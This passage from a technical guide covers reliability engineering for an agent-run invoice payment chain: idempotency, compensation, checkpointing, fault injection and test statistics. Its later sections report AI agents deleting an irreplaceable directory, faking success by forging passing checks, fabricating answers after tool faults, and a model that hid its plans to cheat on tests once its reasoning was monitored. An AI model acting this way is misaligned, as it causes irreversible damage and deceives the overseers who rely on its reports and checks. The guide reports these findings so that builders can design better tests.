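| None | It sends the payment, since it can't have sent one before. |
| Payment started, no answer | It asks the bank about the key. If the bank has no record of it, the harness sends the payment again with the same key. |
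| Payment completed | It uses the recorded answer and sends nothing. |

*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) uses a similar rule. After a lost reply, the agent resends the same identifier and receives the recorded decision.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured what each part contributes. With keys, a log and queries to the outside system, none of 200 crashes and replays led to a repeated effect, compared with 117 of 200 in simpler versions. Without the queries, there were still no repeated effects, but in all 100 crashes that followed an effect, the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. The full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which would matter for a busy service but hardly for 400 payments.

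The outside service also has to help prevent duplicates. In *Nexus* (2026), crashes just after an outside effect caused 18 repeated effects in six runs without a log, and none when there was a log and the service honoured keys. In *UndoBench* (2026), plain retries after a lost reply caused duplicates in all 400 trials on tasks where neither a key nor a database rule prevented them. If a bank doesn't accept keys, the harness has to treat every unanswered payment as one that may or may not have gone through.

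### Compensating for a payment

Keys and logs don't help with the 1.25 euros, because the payment was wrong the first time. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a method for such cases. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating action. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of agents. It saves each action's inputs, outputs and context, and uses the dependencies between actions to order the compensations.

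| Effect | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Ledger entry for 1.25 euros | A correcting entry, with the original left in place |
| Payment of 1.25 euros to the right supplier | A further payment of 1,248.75 euros |
| Payment to the wrong supplier | A request for the money back |
| Email saying that the invoice is paid | A second email with a correction |

The further payment needs its own key. If the harness reused the original key with a new amount, the bank might reject the request or return the result of the first payment. It is better to cap the total paid on an invoice at the invoice amount than to allow only one payment per invoice, because a one-payment limit would block the correction.

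Compensation can also fail, since the wrong supplier may refuse to return the money. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) adopts the rule from sagas that no step may change anything unless a compensation exists for it. The builder should write these compensations in advance, because agents that improvise a clean-up may delete the wrong things. Where no reliable compensation exists, the harness can delay the effect instead. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that holds outgoing actions in an outbox until the whole set has passed validation. In the payment run, this would have stopped both files from reaching the bank until the control total matched.

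If the bank can't confirm what happened to a payment, a person has to find out. In Li's tests, the strongest models asked a person in 87% of cases when they had no way to look up the result. They caused fewer duplicates without a lookup (13%) than with one (28% to 31%), because they relied on lookups that couldn't show a delayed request. Telling a model that the harness will verify any retry can also discourage it from asking. With that message, GPT-6 Sol asked a person in 3% of delayed cases instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. It is safer for the harness to report that the outcome is unknown and give the person the key, the log entry and the bank's last answer.

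### How often to save the state

Saving the state too often wastes time, and saving it too rarely means repeating more work after an error. Let *C* be the time one save takes, *M* the average time between errors and *T* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. An error costs half an interval on average, so repeated work takes up about *T*/(2*M*). The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives Young's approximation from 1974:

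*T* = √(2*CM*)

If a save takes 30 seconds and an error occurs every four hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.5 × 240), or about 15.5 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take about 3.2% of the time, or 6.5% together. Saving every five minutes would raise the total to 11%, and saving every hour would raise it to 13%.

The formula assumes that somebody notices an error immediately. Suppose an error surfaces an hour after it occurs, and the harness keeps only the last three saves, the oldest at most 47 minutes old. All three contain the error, and restoring any of them brings it back. This is a realistic worry for agents because the symptom in Wang and colleagues' runs typically appeared two thirds of a run after the mistake.

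*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyzes how often large computers should save their state when errors are detected late. If the system keeps every save, late detection doesn't change the best interval, because the delay adds the same lost time to each error however often the system saves. If it deletes old saves, it may have no clean one left when an error surfaces. In the paper's example, errors occur every 8.76 hours and surface after about 18 minutes on average, and the system keeps three saves. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing the last clean save during a ten-day job is 1 in 2,617. If a save takes only one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes, so the three saves cover a shorter period and the risk rises to about one half.

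Aupy and colleagues recommend verifying the state right before saving it. If the check catches every error, the last verified save is always clean. Few checks on an agent's work are that reliable, so the harness should keep older saves too. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) also advises keeping more than one.

A chain of agent steps already has checks at its handoffs, so it doesn't need a timer for this. In the payment run, the harness can save the table once it matches the control total and keep that copy until the suppliers have confirmed their payments.

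## Testing whether the chain is under control

Before the company lets the payment chain run unattended, somebody has to judge whether its error rates and catch rates are good enough, and small tests don't establish either.

### How many trials it takes

If a step fails with probability *e*, it gets *n* independent trials all right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that *e* is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, because a step with an error rate of 0.1% would get that many right only about 5% of the time (0.999ⁿ = 0.05 when *n* is about 3,000).

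The same calculation works for a check if the tester plants errors on purpose, called seeded faults. A check that catches 95% of faults would catch 59 in a row only 4.8% of the time. So if a check catches all 59, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of faults like those seeded.

| Failure rate is below | Trials needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
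|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. In the made-up results for 200 payment runs, step six had no failures in 180 attempts, so its failure rate could still be as high as 1.7%, well above its 0.1% share of the error budget.

The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, because even a check that catches only 90% of faults will eventually catch 59 in a row if the tester keeps going. If the builder changes the step after a failure, the count goes back to zero.

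The trials also have to be independent. Running ten jobs 300 times each gives 3,000 trials but evidence about only ten jobs. Khanal and colleagues tested whether repeated runs of a task behave like independent trials and found that they deviate systematically.

Testing a step and its check separately can take much less work than testing them together. Showing directly that fewer than 0.1% of accepted outputs are wrong takes about 3,000 accepted outputs with known answers. Tested separately, 149 outputs without an error are enough to show that the step's error rate is below 2%, and catching 59 out of 59 seeded errors is enough to show that the check misses fewer than 5% of errors. Together, these limits imply that at most about 0.1% of accepted outputs are wrong, but with only 90% confidence, because either limit could be wrong. This method fails if the agent's own errors are harder to catch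 than the seeded ones.

Exact checks need fewer trials. A single wrong amount always changes the sum checked against a control total, so a few tests are enough to confirm that the harness compares the totals and stops when they differ. A model judge or a clerk needs the full 59 trials for each kind of fault.

### Planting faults in the payment run

Fault injection means replacing a step's output with a plausible wrong one and letting the chain continue. The tester records whether a check catches the fault, how many later steps use it and whether the final result changes. A second run from the same state, with the original output, shows what would have happened without the fault. These unaltered runs also show how often the checks reject correct output.

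For the payment run, the tester needs a simulated bank and a copy of the ledger. With the checks described so far, six faults should have these results:

| Planted fault | What catches it | Later steps that use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1, 1,250.00 becomes 1.25. | The control total | None | None |
| After step 2, an invoice carries the name of a similar supplier. | The check that the order belongs to the supplier | Step 3 | None |
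| After step 3, an invoice points to another open order from the same supplier. | Perhaps the judge that compares the goods | Up to three | The payment is right, but the ledger charges the wrong order. |
| After step 4, the third 500-euro invoice has lost its flag. | Nothing | Steps 5 and 6 | The company pays 250 euros too much. |
| After step 5, a line contains another supplier's account number. | The comparison with the supplier register | None | None |
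| At step 6, the bank's interface reports success but makes no payment. | Nothing, until somebody reads the account statement | The ledger entry | The supplier gets no money. |

The checks don't catch the missing flag, because the harness calculates the payment file's expected total from the flags and the totals still agree. The builder can fix this by having the program at step five add up the invoices for each order again.

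Comparing only the final payments would miss the wrong purchase order. This month's payment is correct, but the ledger now shows that order as used up, so next month the chain may flag a valid invoice against it.

Planted faults can also be too easy to notice. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an error passed through a median of five recorded handovers before a symptom appeared. If planted faults in a similar chain cause symptoms after one handover, they probably don't resemble natural errors. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second fault with its own cause contributed to the failure, so planting some faults in pairs is worthwhile.

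### What recent experiments found

Tool faults are most dangerous when they look like ordinary data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) planted nine types of tool fault in 30 tasks with real files and databases. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a scheduled fault. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs still ended with a correct answer, while 6% to 26% ended with a made-up one. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a made-up answer. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the operating system refused access, 15% of runs ended with a made-up answer, and 78% ended with the agent admitting failure or giving no result.

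Messages between agents show the same pattern. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed messages in 15,882 runs, and 80% failed. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate warning, rising to 76% when part of a message was missing. Workflows did better when the receiving agent could get the same evidence another way.

A planted fault tests an agent only if it reaches the agent. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, 118 of the 2,100 faults never took effect because the agent didn't make the call they targeted. Another 84 faults, meant to shorten a tool's output, changed nothing. *When Tools Lie* (2026), which corrupted tool results in mathematics problems, excluded 27 of 248 trials for the same reason. Counting such runs as successes would make an agent look more robust than it is.

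An agent that hardly uses its tools can also look robust. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task. Over 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate barely changed, because the model executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the change.

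The scoring method can also hide the damage. On the same pairs, a panel of three model judges measured a rise of only 2.5 points. The judges compared answers with reference texts that described the task without giving the right answer, whereas Gurram's program recomputed what the tools should have returned.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the missing-payment fault in a simulated airline, where a tool reported a successful flight change but left the booking as it was. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of these they never saw the unchanged booking, in 27 they saw it too late, and in 17 they saw it before relying on the report. Forcing the agent to read the booking again could help in the 84 runs where it saw the booking too late or never, but in the other 17 a program should compare the booking with the report.

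*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) supports such a rule. Agents that designed parts in a single attempt claimed success in 98% of cases, and 64% of those claims were true. When agents had to measure the part first, they claimed success in 81% of cases, and 96% of those claims were true.

The tester should also repeat some faults across retries. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that an ordinary retry can receive clean data if the fault occurs only once. Retrying would then look like an effective check, even though it wouldn't help when a tool is always wrong.

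Checks work better before later steps have transformed the error. Singh and Pawar compared a check after every handoff with the same check at the end of their chain of financial agents. With the handoff checks, 16% of the altered figures survived, against 58% with the end check and 61% with no check. The comparison is biased towards the handoff checks because the end check could report an error but not correct it. But even among the handoff checks, the one after the first agent caught 75% of the alterations, while the one after the third caught only 11%.

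### Estimating reliability from recorded runs

Testing a whole chain at every length takes many runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead fits an absorbing Markov chain to recorded runs. This is a model in which a run moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches success or failure, which it can't leave. Suppose a run is either working or repairing something, with these invented probabilities for the next move:

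| From | Working | Repairing | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 70% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Repairing | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

Let *Q* contain the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, here the first two columns. Let *r* contain the probabilities of moving to success, and let *s* mark the starting state. The probability of success within *d* moves is

*R*(*d*) = *s*(*I* − *Q*ᵈ)(*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*r*

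where *I* is the identity matrix. As *d* grows, *Q*ᵈ vanishes, which leaves *s*(*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*r* as the overall chance of success. The matrix (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ counts how often a run visits each state on average. Here a run visits the working state 4.375 times, with an 18% chance of success each time, so it succeeds with probability 79%. Within five moves the figure is 54%, and within ten it is 71%.

The builder can also estimate how much an improvement would help. If repairs failed 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the extra 10% returned to the working state, the chance of success would rise to 84%.

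To get the probabilities, the method groups similar recorded steps into states and counts the moves between them. It adds one imaginary observation of every possible move so that unseen moves don't get a probability of zero. This is a poor choice for very reliable steps. In a model with six states, a state with 180 visits and no failures would get a failure probability of 1/188, or 0.5%, five times the budget of step six.

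The model assumes that the next move depends only on the current state. The paper accepts the model only if it passes two tests of this assumption. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of moves successful runs took with the number the model predicts. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares the model with one in which the next move also depends on the previous state, with a penalty for the extra parameters. On 15 artificial data sets in which the previous state did matter, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never detected this dependence, while the AIC rejected the simpler model every time.

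In a further test, the method fitted half of the runs in each of seven data sets and predicted the success curves of the other half to within 5.3 percentage points. But these were artificial runs generated by a memoryless model, so the result shows only that the software can recover such a model. An error of 5.3 points would also exceed the payment chain's error budget of 3%.

In the payment run, the assumption fails if the state is just "writing the payment file", because success also depends on whether the table is right. The recorded steps look the same either way, so the two tests may not detect that the assumption fails. The builder would have to split the state into "writing from a right table" and "writing from a wrong table", which requires known answers.

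Singh and Pawar's checks are a real example of such hidden differences. They multiply the three checks' miss rates, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and predict that 10.6% of the altered figures survive. The measured share was 16.2%, and they attribute the gap to reformatted numbers. But the three checks together missed 23.1% of the alterations, more than twice the prediction, because the later checks mostly caught figures that the first had already caught. Only 16.2% survived because some of the missed figures later disappeared without being caught.

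If either test rejects the model, the paper recommends splitting the data, defining the states differently, or making no reliability claim from the model. Passing both tests is weak evidence when there are few runs.

### How a bad chain can pass

Test inputs are often cleaner than real ones, so tests can understate the error rate. At the earlier error rates of 0.1% for English number notation and 5% for Continental, the measured error rate is 0.2% if 2% of the test invoices are Continental. If the real share is 20%, the actual rate is 1.1%. The reference answers can also be wrong. Gurram found that the stored solution contradicted the task in 360 of 945 cases.

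A contract can also assume so much that it rarely applies. Step one's contract assumes that all 400 invoices are legible. If one invoice in 200 is a bad scan, that assumption holds in only 13% of runs. The step could meet its contract in every test, and the company would still have no guarantee in the other 87% of runs.

Checks may miss an agent's errors when they rely on the same misleading information. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research system whose tools worked correctly but printed misleading descriptions of their results, such as omitting that a search had a limit. In one test, model verifiers that read the same text as the agent accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90. When the missing facts were restored, they rejected all 90. Planting errors only in the agent's answers would not have revealed this problem, so a test also needs some errors planted in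 the evidence that both the agent and its verifier read.

A correct result doesn't rule out damage, since some of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found were in runs that solved the task. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, or roughly 0.3% to 1.2% of all solved runs. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of the 65 unsafe actions mentioned earlier, and the people who labeled the steps marked 54% of them as correct. Comparing everything the agent could have changed before and after each test run would catch many of these actions.

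Some agents in the same audit faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks without an automatic check. The audit can't show whether the agents learned to do this in training.

Training a model against a check can teach it to hide the behaviour the check is meant to catch. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned to pass coding tests by ending the program before all the tests had run. When they penalised reasoning that revealed plans to cheat, the model learned to hide those plans and kept cheating.

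Even without training, a chain can overfit to its tests if the builder rewrites the instructions after every failure. Feedback from a check carries a similar risk. If the harness reports that the agent's table is 1,248.75 euros short, the agent can add that amount to any row to make the control total match. Reporting only which supplier's total is wrong is safer, as is keeping some checks and test cases hidden from both the agent and the builder during development.

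### What a reliability claim must state

- The work it covers, including the type of input, the length of the chain, the model and the harness. A claim about 400 printed invoices doesn't extend to 4,000 scanned ones, and a new model needs a new test.
- What counts as a failure, including damage outside the final result and runs that stop without finishing.
- The number of independent jobs and failures, with a confidence limit. "No failures in 180 runs" should come with "so the risk may be as high as 1.7%".
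- How often each assumption held in real work, and what the chain did when it didn't.
- For each check, the kinds of fault planted, how many took effect, how many it caught and how many correct outputs it rejected.
- Which checks and test cases the builder kept out of development, and whether the chain did worse on them.
- Any model used to calculate the result, with its states and the outcome of its tests of fit.
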